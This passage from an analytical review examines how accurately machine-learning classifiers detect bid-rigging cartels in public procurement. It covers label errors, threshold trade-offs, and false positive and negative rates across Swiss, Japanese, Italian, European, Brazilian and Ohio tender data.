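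Imhof and Wallimann balanced the test data as well as the training data. They had 1,474 collusive and 21,340 competitive groups of firms in Italy, but randomly selected equal numbers of each before splitting the data. This doesn't bias the false positive and false negative rates, since each concerns only one class, but it raises precision, the share of flags that are correct. Their best Italian model had a false positive rate of 9.7% and missed 10.1% of the collusive groups. With equal classes, 90% of its flags would be correct. Applied to all the groups in the dataset, the same rates give about 1,325 correct flags and 2,070 wrong ones, a precision of 39%. This is not an estimate for the Turin market, because Imhof and Wallimann built the competitive groups from only 75 of the most frequent honest bidders.

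### Labels that may be wrong

All these calculations assume the labels are correct. The "collusive" labels come from cartels that were caught, which may differ from those that weren't. Imhof and colleagues (2026) cite estimates that authorities detect and convict 10–20% of cartels a year. At a constant rate, a cartel that ran for six years would have a 26–53% chance of escaping. If careless cartels are both easier to catch and easier to recognize from their bids, the false negative rate measured on caught cartels understates the rate for all cartels. The bias would be smaller where a case began with a confession unrelated to bidding patterns.

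The "competitive" label is often less reliable than the "collusive" one, because it usually means that a known cartel had ended or that nobody had found one. Suppose a classifier flags 10% of honest tenders and 80% of rigged ones, and that 10% of the test tenders labeled "competitive" belong to an undiscovered cartel. The classifier would flag 17% of these tenders, made up of 9% that are honest and 8% that are rigged. A researcher would count them all as false positives and report a false-positive rate of 17%, when the true rate is 10%.

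Continued collusion may have inflated the measured false positive rate in Okinawa. In the market for the smallest contracts, the network of Imhof and colleagues (2025) flagged 36 of 143 tenders from the competitive period, a false positive rate of 25%. Imhof and colleagues point to signs that firms in this market kept colluding. If a fifth of the 143 tenders were rigged and the network detected rigged tenders as often as it did in the cartel period, the actual false positive rate would be about 7%.

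The evidence for this is partly circular. Japan's competition authority established collusion only in the market for the largest contracts. *Transnational machine learning with screens for flagging bid-rigging cartels*, by Huber, Imhof and Ishii, reports that a classifier flagged as collusive 90% of the pre-investigation tenders that had no sanctioned bidder. The labels for the other three markets rest on that finding. The signs of later collusion also come from a classifier. If both classifiers misclassify the same innocent pattern as rigging, their results will seem to confirm each other.

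Labeling competitive tenders as collusive makes false negatives look too common. In one Swiss market, the network classified 76 of the 262 tenders from the cartel period as competitive. Outsiders submitted 44% of the bids in those tenders, and cartel members sometimes chose to compete when they expected many rivals, so some of the 76 tenders counted as false negatives were probably competitive.

A measured false positive rate can also be too low. The competitive tenders from Ticino all date from the 13 months after the cartel collapsed, when the lowest bids fell to about 30 percentage points below the engineers' estimates. The engineers had grown used to cartel prices, which explains part of the gap, but firms that have just begun to compete may also bid more erratically than firms in a market that never had a cartel. A classifier could distinguish such tenders from rigged ones and still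 flag many ordinary honest tenders, whose bids lie closer together.

A change in the rules can also distort measured error rates. In January 2006 Okinawa began to invite more firms to each tender and stopped revealing their names beforehand, while Japan raised its fines for collusion. Imhof and Wallimann took their competitive groups from the period after these changes and their collusive ones from before the investigation. Their classifier may therefore have learned some effects of the new rules along with those of collusion.

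Undiscovered cartels in the training data are harder to notice. If a classifier learns their bids as examples of honest competition, it tends to clear similar tenders in the test sample. Those tenders are mislabeled in the same way, so a researcher counts the false negatives as correct answers.

Sometimes researchers have to choose the labels themselves. Swedish courts, for example, found scattered agreements but no systematic cartel, so Imhof and colleagues labelled all tenders in two regions from 1995 to 2000 as collusive, and all those in two northern regions from 2002 to 2009 as competitive. A classifier may then treat any difference between the regions or the years as a sign of collusion.

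### What happens when labels are flipped

To test how wrong labels affect accuracy, Huber and Imhof swapped the labels on a random 15% of their tenders, so that rigged tenders counted as competitive and vice versa. Accuracy fell from 84% to 72.5% for the lasso and 73.5% for the ensemble, which they considered still satisfactory given how much error they had introduced.

The classifiers actually did better than that. Huber and Imhof relabelled the observations and then split them as in their main analysis, which means that about 15% of the test labels were wrong as well. Even a perfect classifier would have scored only 85%. Let a be the classifier's accuracy against the true labels. On the 85% of test tenders with correct labels, it agrees with the label whenever it is right. On the other 15%, it agrees only when it is wrong. If its errors are unrelated to the flips, then:

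0.735 = 0.85a + 0.15(1 − a)

This gives a = 0.836, so the ensemble's true accuracy was still about 84%, almost the same as without flipped labels. The lasso's was 82%. Nearly all of the apparent loss in accuracy came from scoring the classifiers against incorrect labels.

The same reasoning applies to each type of error. The ensemble's measured false positive rate was 27%, but a rate of about 17% fits these results.

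Randomly flipped labels are the mildest kind of label error, because they follow no pattern that an algorithm could learn. Real errors come in clusters, because when a cartel goes undiscovered, all the tenders it rigged are wrongly labelled as competitive. These tenders look alike, so the classifier can learn the mistake. The random-flip test therefore shows only that the method tolerates scattered clerical errors, and a missed cartel could still mislead it.

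### Learning from noisy or missing labels

Researchers can deal with doubtful labels by using only the clearest cases, as Huber and Imhof did by including only complete cartels. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also makes the test easier than screening a real market, where an authority has to classify the ambiguous tenders too.

Positive-unlabelled learning instead drops the assumption that every tender outside a known cartel is honest. The algorithm gets a set of confirmed cases and an unlabelled set that mixes collusive and honest tenders. It infers what honest tenders look like by subtracting the confirmed pattern from the mixture. Ivanov's *DEDPUL* (2019) presents one such method and notes that an unbiased classifier requires knowing what share of the mixture belongs to the confirmed class.

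A simple calculation shows why. Suppose 70% of the tenders from confirmed cartels have a coefficient of variation below 4%, compared with 20% of the unlabelled tenders. If α is the share of unlabelled tenders that are rigged, and h is the share of honest tenders below 4%, then:

0.20 = 0.70α + h(1 − α)

An authority that flagged every tender below 4% would have a false positive rate of 14% if 10% of the unlabelled tenders are rigged, and 7.5% if 20% are. The same data fit both cases, so the false positive rate is unknown without an estimate of how common rigging is. The calculation also assumes that undiscovered cartels bid like the ones that were caught.

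Researchers have applied positive-unlabelled learning to Russian auctions to look for corruption rather than bid rigging. They used presumably honest cases, rather than guilty ones, as the confirmed set. Ivanov and Nesterov's *Stealed-bid Auctions* (2019) looks for officials who leak rivals' bids to a favoured firm, and treats runners-up as fair and winners as possibly corrupt. According to Ефимов, this led to an estimate that 9% of some 600,000 auctions were affected. *Detecting corruption in single-bidder auctions via positive-unlabelled learning* (2021) treats auctions with several bidders as competitive and leaves those with a single bidder unlabelled.

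Neither choice would work well for cartels. The runner-up in a rigged tender is often a cartel member, and cover bids mean that a rigged tender can have several bidders. The supposedly honest set would then contain many rigged tenders, and the algorithm would learn to classify them as honest.

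## What error rates have studies found on known cartels?

In the studies compared below, machine-learning classifiers at their default thresholds wrongly flagged between about 7% and 43% of competitive cases. In the studies that also report false negative rates, the classifiers missed between 3% and 38% of collusive cases. Most of this variation comes from which cartels and tenders the researchers used for testing, and little from the choice of algorithm.

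### Four complete cartels

Huber and Imhof knew of no earlier study that had directly measured both kinds of error for a method of detecting cartels. Their 584 Swiss tenders, 299 of them rigged, contained 3,799 bids for work worth about 370 million francs. At the default threshold of 0.5, their two methods made these errors:

- **Lasso:** 18% false positives and 14% false negatives.
- **Ensemble:** 15% false positives and 17% false negatives.

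The lasso and the ensemble both had an accuracy of 84%. In a typical test sample of 71 competitive and 75 rigged tenders, the lasso would wrongly flag 13 competitive tenders and miss 11 rigged ones, while the ensemble would wrongly flag 10 and miss 13.

The ensemble lost this advantage on a cartel held out of training, where its false positive rate rose to 25% while the lasso's fell to 13%. The lasso's false negative rate on that cartel was 21%. An authority that chose the ensemble because it produced fewer false positives in the random splits would have had almost twice as many as with the lasso on a new cartel.

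These results also come from favourable conditions. Huber and Imhof call their data a near-ideal setting, because no honest outsider disturbed the bids in the cartel periods and the firms stuck to their agreements.

### What a higher threshold costs

An authority that finds a false-positive rate of 15% or 18% too high can raise the threshold, but it will then miss more rigged tenders. In Huber and Imhof's tests, both methods wrongly flagged about 10% of competitive tenders and missed about 30% of rigged ones at a threshold of 0.7. At 0.8, they missed 40–45% of rigged tenders. Raising the ensemble's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 lowered its false-positive rate by about 5 percentage points and raised its false-negative rate by about 13 points. Across all 584 tenders, that would mean roughly 13 fewer wrong flags and 38 more missed tenders. Huber and Imhof concluded that a threshold between 0.5 and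 0.7 suited their data best.

In *On suspicious tracks*, Wallimann and Sticher (2023) built a screening tool for the Swiss Federal Railways. They had no known railway cartel to train it on, so they used 519 rigged and 538 competitive road-building tenders from the Ticino, See-Gaster and Graubünden cartel cases. Raising the threshold of their random forest to about 0.7 cut the false positive rate from around 19% to 8%, and accuracy hardly changed.

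Unchanged accuracy doesn't mean that the improvement was free. Competitive tenders made up 51% of the sample, so accuracy is close to a plain average of the shares that the classifier gets right in each class. If the false positive rate falls by 11 points and accuracy stays the same, the false negative rate must rise by about 11 points. Wallimann and Sticher don't report it, but with an accuracy of 80% it would go from about 21% to 32%:

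| Threshold | Huber and Imhof's ensemble: false positives / false negatives | Wallimann and Sticher's random forest: false positives / false negatives (implied) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15% / 17% | 19% / 21% |
| 0.7 | 10% / 30% | 8% / 32% |

At a threshold of 0.7, the two classifiers perform about equally well. At 0.5, Huber and Imhof's ensemble makes fewer errors of both kinds. This gap could come from the data, since the two studies share only some of their cartels, or from the algorithm. A random forest's score is the share of its trees that predict collusion, so a threshold of 0.5 may not mean the same as it does for an ensemble. Chance may also contribute, because a single test sample in the later study had only about 135 competitive tenders, while Huber and Imhof averaged over 100 splits.

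Wallimann and Sticher redrew the training and test samples 2,000 times to check how much the split affects accuracy. The random forest's accuracy was between 78% and 86% in 95% of the draws. The 78.5% they report for it is near the bottom of that range. Logistic regression scored 77.7%, and an ensemble called a super learner scored 81.3%. For these two methods, they report accuracy and F1 but not separate false-positive and false-negative rates.

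They also fitted a single decision tree, which a purchasing manager could apply by hand. After pruning, the tree tested only whether the bids' coefficient of variation was below 5.3%. This rule classified 80% of the test tenders correctly, about as many as a forest of 1,000 trees. For complete cartels of one type, in one industry and one country, the spread of the bids seems to contain most of the available information.

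The rates from road building did not carry over to the railways. Wallimann and Sticher ran the random forest on 1,206 railway tenders, and at a threshold of 0.5 it flagged 102, or 8.5%. With a false positive rate of 19%, it would have flagged about 229 if all the tenders were honest. Nobody knows which railway tenders were rigged, if any, but unless the classifier flags honest tenders more readily than rigged ones, its false positive rate there was at most 8.5%.

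### Cartels that face outsiders

Cartels are easier to detect when every bidder in a tender is a member. Wallimann and colleagues tested a random forest on See-Gaster and Graubünden tenders in which cartel members bid against outsiders. They formed five overlapping samples by raising the minimum number of cartel members per tender. The cartel's share of the bidders averaged 71% in the broadest sample, which had at least two members per tender, and 88% in the narrowest, which had at least six.

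With ordinary screens, which are computed from all the bids in a tender, the classifier was 61% accurate in the broadest sample and 77% accurate in the narrowest, compared with 83% for complete cartels. Both classes had equal weight in the test, so random guessing would have been 50% accurate. In the broadest sample, the classifier wrongly flagged 39% of competitive tenders and missed 38% of collusive ones.

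The best model with subgroup screens, which are calculated from every set of three or four bids, had an accuracy of 67% to 84%. Its false positive rate was 35% and its false negative rate 29% in the broadest sample, compared with 19% and 13% in the narrowest. But this model also used the number of bids and the contract's value. Without them, subgroup and ordinary screens together had an accuracy of 65% to 82%, 3 to 5.5 percentage points higher than ordinary screens alone.

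The extra gain from the number of bids may be an artefact of how the samples were built. A tender with six cartel members and at least one outsider must have at least seven bids. The competitive tenders apparently had no such minimum, because a fixed rule cleared the same 90.1% of them in all five samples, which suggests that all five used the same competitive tenders. In the three narrower samples, the number of bids was the most important predictor. A classifier can do well there by treating many bids as a sign of collusion, but in a real market that would produce false positives among the most competitive tenders.

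The fixed rule is the hand-built one described earlier, with a cut-off for the coefficient of variation and another for the gap between the two lowest bids. Unlike the machine-learning classifiers, it doesn't learn from the data. Its false positive rate was only 10%, but it missed 67% of the tenders rigged by complete cartels and 85–91% of those where outsiders also bid. In Ticino the same rule missed only 15%, probably because its cut-offs came partly from that case. When Wallimann and colleagues let a decision tree choose new cut-offs for the same two screens, accuracy on complete cartels rose from 62% to 82%, about the same as with the full set of screens. Most of the benefit of machine learning here came from fitting the cut-offs to the market.

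Some of the false negatives may not be errors, because cartel members sometimes competed when they expected many rivals. This would also help explain why accuracy fell as the share of outsiders rose.

Wallimann and colleagues simulated cartels that face honest competitors. They took the Ticino tenders, in which everybody colluded, and added between one and five artificial honest bids to each rigged tender, based on the spread of bids after the cartel collapsed. With five outsiders, ordinary screens gave 25% false positives and 22% false negatives, while ordinary and subgroup screens together gave 11% and 16%. Oddly, the model with both types of screen was more accurate with five outsiders (86%) than with one (77%) or none (83%). This is probably because only the rigged tenders received extra bids. Several screens change with the number of bids, so the rigged tenders became easier to tell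 apart from the competitive ones for a reason unrelated to collusion. The false positive rate fell from 19% to 11% even though the competitive tenders stayed the same. These rates are also imprecise because there were only 33 competitive tenders.

Accuracy also depends on the type of work. When Wallimann and colleagues dropped civil engineering contracts and kept only road construction and asphalting, the accuracy of ordinary screens in the broadest sample rose by about 6 percentage points. Civil engineering jobs differ more from one another, which may make honest bids harder to compare.

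### Groups and pairs of firms

Classifiers that judge groups of three firms have the lowest published error rates. Imhof and Wallimann tested four algorithms in each of three countries, on equal numbers of collusive and competitive groups:

- **Okinawa.** Accuracy was between 92% and 95%. The best algorithm, a random forest, had 7% false positives and 3% false negatives.
- **Switzerland.** Accuracy was between 87% and 91%. The super learner did best, with 9% false positives and 10% false negatives.
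- **Italy.** Accuracy was between 85% and 90%. The super learner again did best, with about 10% of each error.

In Okinawa, a classifier that judged tenders from their screens alone had an error rate of about 11%, so the switch to groups cut errors by up to half. Errors fell this much even though the screens summarize very few tenders per group. The Okinawan groups had met in only 3.4 tenders on average, compared with 21 to 45 in Switzerland. But all the groups bid for the same class of contract on the same islands, and the typical coefficient of variation for collusive groups was a third of that for competitive ones (1.1% against 3.2%), compared with half in Switzerland.

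The Italian case is a tougher test of the method because Turin did not award contracts to the lowest bidder. Firms offered discounts on a reserve price, and the contract went to the firm whose discount was closest below an average calculated from the bids. The suspected cartel firms made up about 10% of the bidders and won 80% of the contracts. Bid rigging still reduced the spread of bids within groups, and the same screens remained the most informative.

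The 3% and 7% error rates from Okinawa are best read as lower limits for a real search, because of the overlapping and unmixed groups described earlier.

Huber and Imhof (2023) trained an image-recognition network on plots of how firms bid against each other. Imhof and colleagues put its average accuracy at 95% within one country, for complete cartels only, and give no separate error rates for that result.

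Results from econometric tests are harder to compare with these figures. *Cartel detection in public procurement* (Lundberg, 2025) evaluates five such tests. The best-known econometric tests, by Bajari and Ye (2003), are applied to pairs of firms. The first estimates how bids depend on costs and checks whether the unexplained parts of two firms' bids move together, which they shouldn't if the firms bid independently. The second checks whether the firms respond to their costs in the same way. In Ticino, as noted above, such tests often produced false negatives, missing the collusion. Huber and Imhof wrote in 2019 that, as far as they knew, nobody had properly assessed any of the other detection methods on separate test data, so the older literature offers no comparable pair of error rates.

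### Seventy-three cartels in seven countries

The studies described so far use complete lists of bids from a handful of cartels. *Public procurement cartels*, published in the *International Journal of Industrial Organization* in January 2026, covers 73 cartels in Bulgaria, France, Hungary, Latvia, Portugal, Spain and Sweden. It uses the contract records that governments routinely publish, which rarely include the prices of losing bids, so a classifier can't compute the coefficient of variation or the normalized distance. The classifier instead uses indicators such as the number of bids, subcontracting, joint bids, the final price relative to the buyer's estimate, and how many buyers and markets a firm serves. Another indicator is how far the first digits of contract prices depart from Benford's law, under which 1 is the most common first digit and 9 the least common.

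The data are rough. The price relative to the estimate is missing for 71% of the contracts. A contract is labelled collusive if a convicted firm won it during the cartel period, whatever the product, and competitive if the same firm won it afterwards. Some contracts labelled collusive were therefore probably honest. The data include 6,548 collusive contracts, 71% of them from Spain, and 9,068 competitive ones.

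The study puts the same algorithms through three tests of increasing difficulty. In the first, the test contracts are a random sample, so the training data includes other contracts from the same cartels. The second test leaves whole cartels out of the training data, and the third leaves out whole countries. The table also gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for random guessing.

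| Test | Random forest: accuracy | Random forest: false positives | Random forest: AUC | Logistic regression: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random contracts | 84% | 12% | 0.90 | 76% |
| Unseen cartels | 72% | 43% | 0.66 | 71% |
| Unseen countries | 69% | 20% | 0.58 | 71% |

In one test sample for the first test, the random forest wrongly flagged 234 of 1,753 competitive contracts (13%) and missed 225 of 1,189 collusive ones (19%). The study doesn't report false negative rates for the two harder tests, and they can't be calculated from the averages because the mix of collusive and competitive contracts varies so much between cartels and countries.

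The random forest beat logistic regression by 8 points on random contracts, but only matched it on unseen cartels and did slightly worse on unseen countries. The forest's extra flexibility apparently helped it recognize particular cartels but did little to help it recognize cartels in general. Information about the market also helped. Without predictors that are fixed before bidding, such as the type of product, accuracy on random contracts was 74–78%.

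The 69% accuracy on unseen countries also overstates how well the classifier works, because most of the labelled contracts in five of the seven countries are competitive. A program that never flagged anything would average 63% if each country counted equally, or 58% if all contracts were pooled. With an AUC of 0.58, the classifier ranks contracts only slightly better than chance, so the drop in false positives from 43% to 20% is not a real improvement. Most likely the classifier flags fewer contracts, both collusive and competitive, in an unfamiliar country.

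Cartels are difficult to detect partly because different types can have opposite effects on the number of bids. The random forest predicts a high risk both when a firm's tenders attract very few bids, which fits bid suppression, and when they attract very many, which fits cover bidding. A classifier trained on one type of cartel can therefore miss the other.

When the researchers trained and tested on a single cartel, accuracy rose to 93–97%. The article's main text gives no other measure for those models. García Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) found a smaller gap with seven cartels in five countries, all from one sector and using one strategy. According to *Public procurement cartels*, their models' accuracy was 81–95% on single cases and 82–86% on the pooled data.

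### Accuracy and the variety of the test cases

The next table lists the main results roughly in order from the most uniform test cases to the most varied. A dash means the source gives no figure.

| Study | Test cases | Accuracy | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Public procurement cartels* | contracts from one cartel | 93–97% | – | – |
| Imhof and Wallimann | groups of firms, Okinawa | 95% | 7% | 3% |
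| Imhof and Wallimann | groups of firms, three Swiss cartels | 91% | 9% | 10% |
| Imhof and Wallimann | groups of firms, eight Italian cartels | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Huber and Imhof, lasso | tenders, four complete Swiss cartels | 84% | 18% | 14% |
| Huber and Imhof, ensemble | the same tenders | 84% | 15% | 17% |
| Wallimann and Sticher, random forest | tenders, three Swiss cartels | 79% | 19% | – |
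| Wallimann and colleagues, best model | tenders with few outsiders | 84% | 19% | 13% |
| Wallimann and colleagues, best model | tenders with more outsiders | 67% | 35% | 29% |
| García Rodríguez and colleagues | seven cartels, five countries | 82–86% | – | – |
| *Public procurement cartels* | random contracts, 73 cartels | 84% | 12–13% | 19% |
| *Public procurement cartels* | unseen cartels | 72% | 43% | – |
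| *Public procurement cartels* | unseen countries | 69% | 20% | – |

Accuracy falls as the test cases become more varied. Comparing rows from different studies makes the evidence for this look stronger than it is, because the group results at the top are for a different unit and the European results at the bottom are based on poorer data and looser labels. The best evidence comes from comparisons within a study, where only the test cases change. Accuracy fell by 12 percentage points in the European data when the test cartels were new to the classifier, and by 17 points in the Swiss data as more bidders from outside the cartel entered the tenders.

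Classifiers aren't always less accurate on new cartels. Huber and Imhof's ensemble was about as accurate on unseen Swiss cartels as on familiar ones, probably because all four Swiss cartels rigged similar road contracts by similar means. The European cartels had less in common. An authority with full bid records from a sector much like the training data can hope for total error rates near the Swiss ones, although the split between false positives and false negatives may be quite different. An authority searching ordinary European contract records for unknown cartels should expect results closer to those for unseen European cartels, where the four algorithms wrongly flagged between 35% and 43% of competitive contracts.

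## Why are honest bidders flagged, and do error rates hold in new markets?

A classifier uses bid prices, which can look rigged even when bidders haven't colluded. Harrington and Imhof define a collusive marker as a pattern more consistent with collusion than with competition. But how well a pattern fits competition depends on the market. The median coefficient of variation for competitive tenders is about 7% in Switzerland and 5% in Okinawa, so a spread that looks suspiciously narrow among Swiss road builders can be normal among Okinawan ones.

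### Innocent reasons for suspicious bids

Firms with similar costs make similar bids. If they use the same machines, pay the same wages and are pricing a simple job such as resurfacing, the coefficient of variation of their bids will be low even if they haven't colluded.

A shared supplier has the same effect. Take the honest tender B from earlier, with bids of 100, 103, 112 and 121 thousand francs, and suppose the job also needs asphalt, which all four firms buy from the same plant for 200 thousand. The bids become 300, 303, 312 and 321 thousand. The gaps between them are unchanged, but their average almost triples, so the coefficient of variation drops from 8.7% to 3.1%. The normalized distance and skewness depend only on the gaps, so they stay the same. The score from the two-screen formula rises from 0.04 to 0.56, which is a false positive at the default threshold.

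A cost advantage affects the normalized distance and skewness instead. If one firm owns the only asphalt plant near the site and its rivals must haul asphalt from further away, the owner can bid well below a cluster of losing bids, as a cartel's designated winner would. Plants matter enough to road builders that, according to Imhof and colleagues (2025), the Finnish asphalt cartel gave priority to members with a mixing plant in the region, and one of the Swedish agreements prohibited a firm from building a plant.

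Buyers' own rules can also push honest bids closer together. Okinawa's prefectural government rejects any bid above a reserve price or below a lowest acceptable price. According to *Transnational machine learning with screens for flagging bid-rigging cartels*, the prefecture announced the reserve price before each tender until January 2006, and after that it published its engineers' cost estimate, which is usually slightly higher. Firms that are unsure of their costs can bid close to the published figure, and they gain nothing by bidding above the reserve price. Both effects lower the coefficient of variation.

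The lower limit narrows the range of bids further. It was secret, but firms could guess it because it was 80% of the reserve price in three-quarters of tenders until 2006 and between 80% and 85% afterwards. Bids spread evenly between 85% and 100% of the reserve price have a coefficient of variation of about 4.7%. Competitive tenders in Okinawa averaged 4.6%, compared with 8.05% in Switzerland. The normalized distance, by contrast, makes these tenders look less collusive, because the lowest bids nearly coincide when several firms aim for the limit. For the largest contracts, its median after January 2006 was 0.28, far below the values above 2 that are typical of Swiss cartels.

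In some markets, the same firms inevitably bid against each other often. Okinawa Prefecture consists of 47 islands, which makes it difficult for firms to enter each other's markets, and the government invited bidders according to their rank. Repeated meetings make the bid rotation screen, which checks whether firms that often meet take turns winning, less reliable, though they don't narrow the spread of bids. Honest firms may also take turns, because a firm that has just won a large job has less spare capacity and bids higher on the next one. The Okinawan cartel allocated contracts partly by each firm's distance from the site and backlog of orders, which also help determine who can bid lowest under competition. In a graph attention network, repeated meetings also strengthen the links between tenders, so a misleading tender has more influence on the tenders linked to it.

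Finally, tacit collusion can lower the coefficient of variation. Past bids are often public, and a firm that studies them may decide on its own that undercutting its rivals isn't worth it. Lawful restraint can also reduce the number of bids. Members of the Ohio school milk cartel bid high or not at all when another dairy had traditionally supplied a district. A dairy might do the same without any agreement because it expects the incumbent to win. The bids would look identical, so no screen could distinguish the two cases.

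Most of these causes apply to a whole market. A price floor or a shared asphalt plant affects every honest tender there, and a classifier trained elsewhere cannot adjust for it.

### From Switzerland to Japan and back

The OECD notes that authorities rarely disclose how often their screens succeed. Most evidence about new markets therefore comes from researchers who test classifiers on known cartels left out of the training data. The easiest test uses a new cartel in the same country and industry. In Huber and Imhof's test on four Swiss cartels, described earlier, the ensemble's accuracy stayed about the same, but its false positive rate rose from 15% to 25%.

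The share of rigged tenders differed between the training and test data, which may have contributed. When the cartel with the most tenders was held out, for example, 65% of the training tenders were rigged but only 35% of the test tenders were, which could make a classifier flag too often. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because the lasso was trained on the same tenders and its false positive rate fell. The 25% is also an average over four cartels, so a quarter of competitive tenders may have been wrongly flagged in each market, or nearly all of the errors may have come from one.

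*Transnational machine learning* paired the same Swiss data with data from Okinawa. The next table shows the ensemble's errors with different sets of screens. Screens of spread include the coefficient of variation, and centred screens have the country's average subtracted.

| Training data | Test data | Screens | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okinawa | Okinawa | all | 12% | 10% |
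| Switzerland | Okinawa | all | 20% | 7% |
| Switzerland | Okinawa | spread and asymmetry | 30% | 9% |
| Switzerland | Okinawa | all except spread | 13% | 14% |
| Switzerland | Okinawa | all, centred | 10% | 10% |
| Okinawa | Switzerland | all | 13% | 16% |

The errors fit the explanation based on price limits. Honest Okinawan bids are about as close together as rigged Swiss ones, so a classifier trained on Swiss tenders flags too many of them. Dropping the screens that measure the spread of bids removes most of the excess. A random forest used on its own did much worse on both kinds of error. Trained on Swiss tenders with all the screens, it missed 53% of the rigged Okinawan tenders and wrongly flagged 26% of the competitive ones.

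Centring worked partly because about half of the tenders in both countries were rigged. In the Swiss data, the overall average coefficient of variation is 5.7%. After centring, the average rigged tender is at −2.3 percentage points and the average competitive one at +2.4. In a market with no cartel and honest bids spread as widely as in Switzerland, the overall average would be 8.05%. An honest tender with a coefficient of 5.8% would then be at −2.3, the same as the average rigged tender in the training data. Centring could therefore create false positives in markets without cartels.

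For new markets, Imhof and Wallimann recommend a benchmark based on how much bid rigging changes the screens rather than on the screens' levels. This avoids comparing Okinawan levels with Swiss ones, but an authority can only measure a change if it has data from an earlier or later period to compare.

Other transfers between countries also had mixed results:

- Huber and Imhof (2023), in *Flagging cartel participants with deep learning based on convolutional neural networks*, classified firms from images of their bids. Imhof and colleagues put the method's accuracy at 95% within a country and 84% across countries. An earlier version of the paper, *Deep learning for detecting bid rigging* (2021), notes that the transfer also made the error rates for collusive and competitive cases noticeably unequal.
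- Gomes and colleagues trained models on one market and applied them to others without any further training data. As described earlier, their Japanese models flagged almost nothing in Brazil.
- Aaltio, Buri and colleagues (2023), in *Complementary bidding and cartel detection*, applied Huber and Imhof's 2019 method to two Nordic asphalt cartels. It gave a significantly higher probability of collusion for the cartel period in only one of the two markets. A different statistical test, developed by Clark and colleagues, correctly rejected competition in both.

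Wallimann and Sticher advise buyers to use algorithms trained on other countries' data "only with great reluctance".

### Error rates market by market

The most detailed figures come from Imhof and colleagues, who held out one market at a time in their 2025 study. With the best settings, their graph attention network averaged 91% accuracy across eight Swiss and Okinawan markets, and 84% across 11 markets after they added Finland, Sweden and Brazil. The other settings gave 80–83% across the 11 markets.

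The table below gives the network's error rates in each market, calculated from the paper's counts of misclassified tenders in each class. False positive rates are before the slash and false negative rates are after it. The Okinawan markets run from A+, with the largest contracts, to C, with the smallest. The ensemble scores each tender individually, using that tender's screens.

| Held-out market | Network, 8 markets | Network, 11 markets | Ensemble, 11 markets |
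|---|---|---|---|
| Okinawa A+ | 0% / 2% | 0% / 15% | 26% / 4% |
| Okinawa A | 7% / 6% | 16% / 5% | 9% / 12% |
| Okinawa B | 5% / 0% | 4% / 1% | 57% / 2% |
| Okinawa C | 25% / 3% | 37% / 5% | 55% / 7% |
| Swiss A | 4% / 3% | 1% / 19% | 26% / 48% |
| Swiss B | 1% / 4% | 1% / 7% | 21% / 16% |
| Swiss C | 10% / 29% | 5% / 33% | 18% / 54% |
| Swiss D | 47% / 17% | 61% / 3% | 34% / 12% |
| Finland | – | 32% / 18% | 21% / 34% |
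| Sweden | – | 28% / 29% | 28% / 40% |
| Brazil | – | 22% / 50% | 24% / 75% |
| All tenders together | 9% / 8% | 16% / 15% | 27% / 29% |

(The Swedish rates are based on 160 competitive tenders, the number in the paper's results. Its description of the data lists 142.)

The average of 84% combines two different situations. Accuracy averaged 89% for the eight Swiss and Okinawan markets, where the training data included three other markets from the same country, and 71% for Finland, Sweden and Brazil, where it included none. Across those last three countries, the network wrongly flagged 29% of competitive tenders and missed 26% of rigged ones. These figures are more relevant to an authority that has no labelled cases of its own.

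Error rates on the same tenders can also change a great deal with the training data. When trained only on Swiss and Okinawan markets, the ensemble wrongly flagged 24% of the competitive tenders in Okinawa B. Adding training data from Finland, Sweden and Brazil raised this rate to 57%, but lowered the rate in Okinawa C from 79% to 55%.

### Holding out a whole country

Hermstrüwer and Imhof, in *Cross-Jurisdictional Machine Predictions in Antitrust* (2026), ran a stricter test by holding out one jurisdiction at a time. They used nearly 30,000 bids from Switzerland, Finland, Sweden, Japan, Brazil and the United States, and combined three algorithms based on decision trees. Their summary for the website ProMarket gives accuracy but not separate false positive and false negative rates.

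The best result was in Finland, where the models classified nearly 90% of bids correctly. Accuracy there was 76% with screens computed from each tender alone, close to the 73–75% in the 2025 study. The improvement came from measures that follow each firm over time, such as its average over its last five tenders or over all of them. Accuracy in Sweden and Switzerland was above 75%.

In the Finnish data from the 2025 study, cartel members in rigged tenders submitted 31% of all bids. If Hermstrüwer and Imhof labelled the same bids as collusive, a program that never flagged anything would be 69% accurate. An accuracy of 76% would then be a modest improvement over flagging nothing, and 90% would be a large one.

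Following firms over time also changes which firms are misclassified. An honest firm that habitually bids close to its rivals will have a suspicious average, which counts against every bid it makes. If a firm stops colluding, its old bids also stay in its average for years.

Under Japan's price limits, competitive bids resemble collusive bids elsewhere, which caused what Hermstrüwer and Imhof call "a flood of false positives". The network in the 2025 study wrongly flagged none of the 57 competitive tenders in Okinawa A+, but it had trained on three other Okinawan markets with the same kind of price limits, while Hermstrüwer and Imhof left all the Japanese data out of training.

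In the 2026 study, training on Japanese data also did not help to predict collusion in Finland, Sweden or Switzerland. In the earlier Swiss-Japanese study, however, an ensemble trained only on data from Okinawa was 86% accurate in Switzerland. The choice of algorithms may explain the difference. All three algorithms in the 2026 study are based on decision trees, while the earlier ensemble combined trees with other methods. The ensemble's random forest, which is also based on trees, was only 60% accurate in Switzerland when trained on the same Okinawa data and used alone.

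To find out why a model flagged a bid, Hermstrüwer and Imhof used SHAP values, which show how much each screen contributed to a prediction. An investigator could use them to spot a flag that rests almost entirely on the coefficient of variation, which would be weak grounds for suspicion in a market with price limits.

### Oil contracts and school milk

The Brazilian cartel rigged contracts for oil infrastructure, and models trained on construction data failed to detect it. Oil projects are large and differ from one another, so even honest bids are far apart. The coefficient of variation of bids averaged 17.3% in competitive Brazilian tenders and 6.8% in rigged ones. Rigging narrowed the spread, but only to about the level of honest road-building bids in Switzerland.

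Imhof and colleagues gave a different reason why their network missed half of the rigged tenders in Brazil. They thought it had too few Brazilian tenders, especially rigged ones, to learn robust patterns. This is hard to reconcile with their method, since they left the Brazilian tenders out of training when they tested on Brazil. A shortage of tenders could still weaken the network's averaging over linked tenders, but the difference in levels is a more convincing explanation. It also explains why the ensemble, which doesn't use links, missed 75% of the rigged tenders.

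The network failed on Ohio school milk tenders after being trained on the 11 other markets with known cartels. It flagged 27% of the competitive milk tenders and only 22% of the rigged ones. Because most of the tenders were competitive, 186 of its 230 flags were wrong. Its overall accuracy was 62%, compared with 78% for never flagging anything. Hermstrüwer and Imhof's models also failed on the milk data, doing worse than a coin flip.

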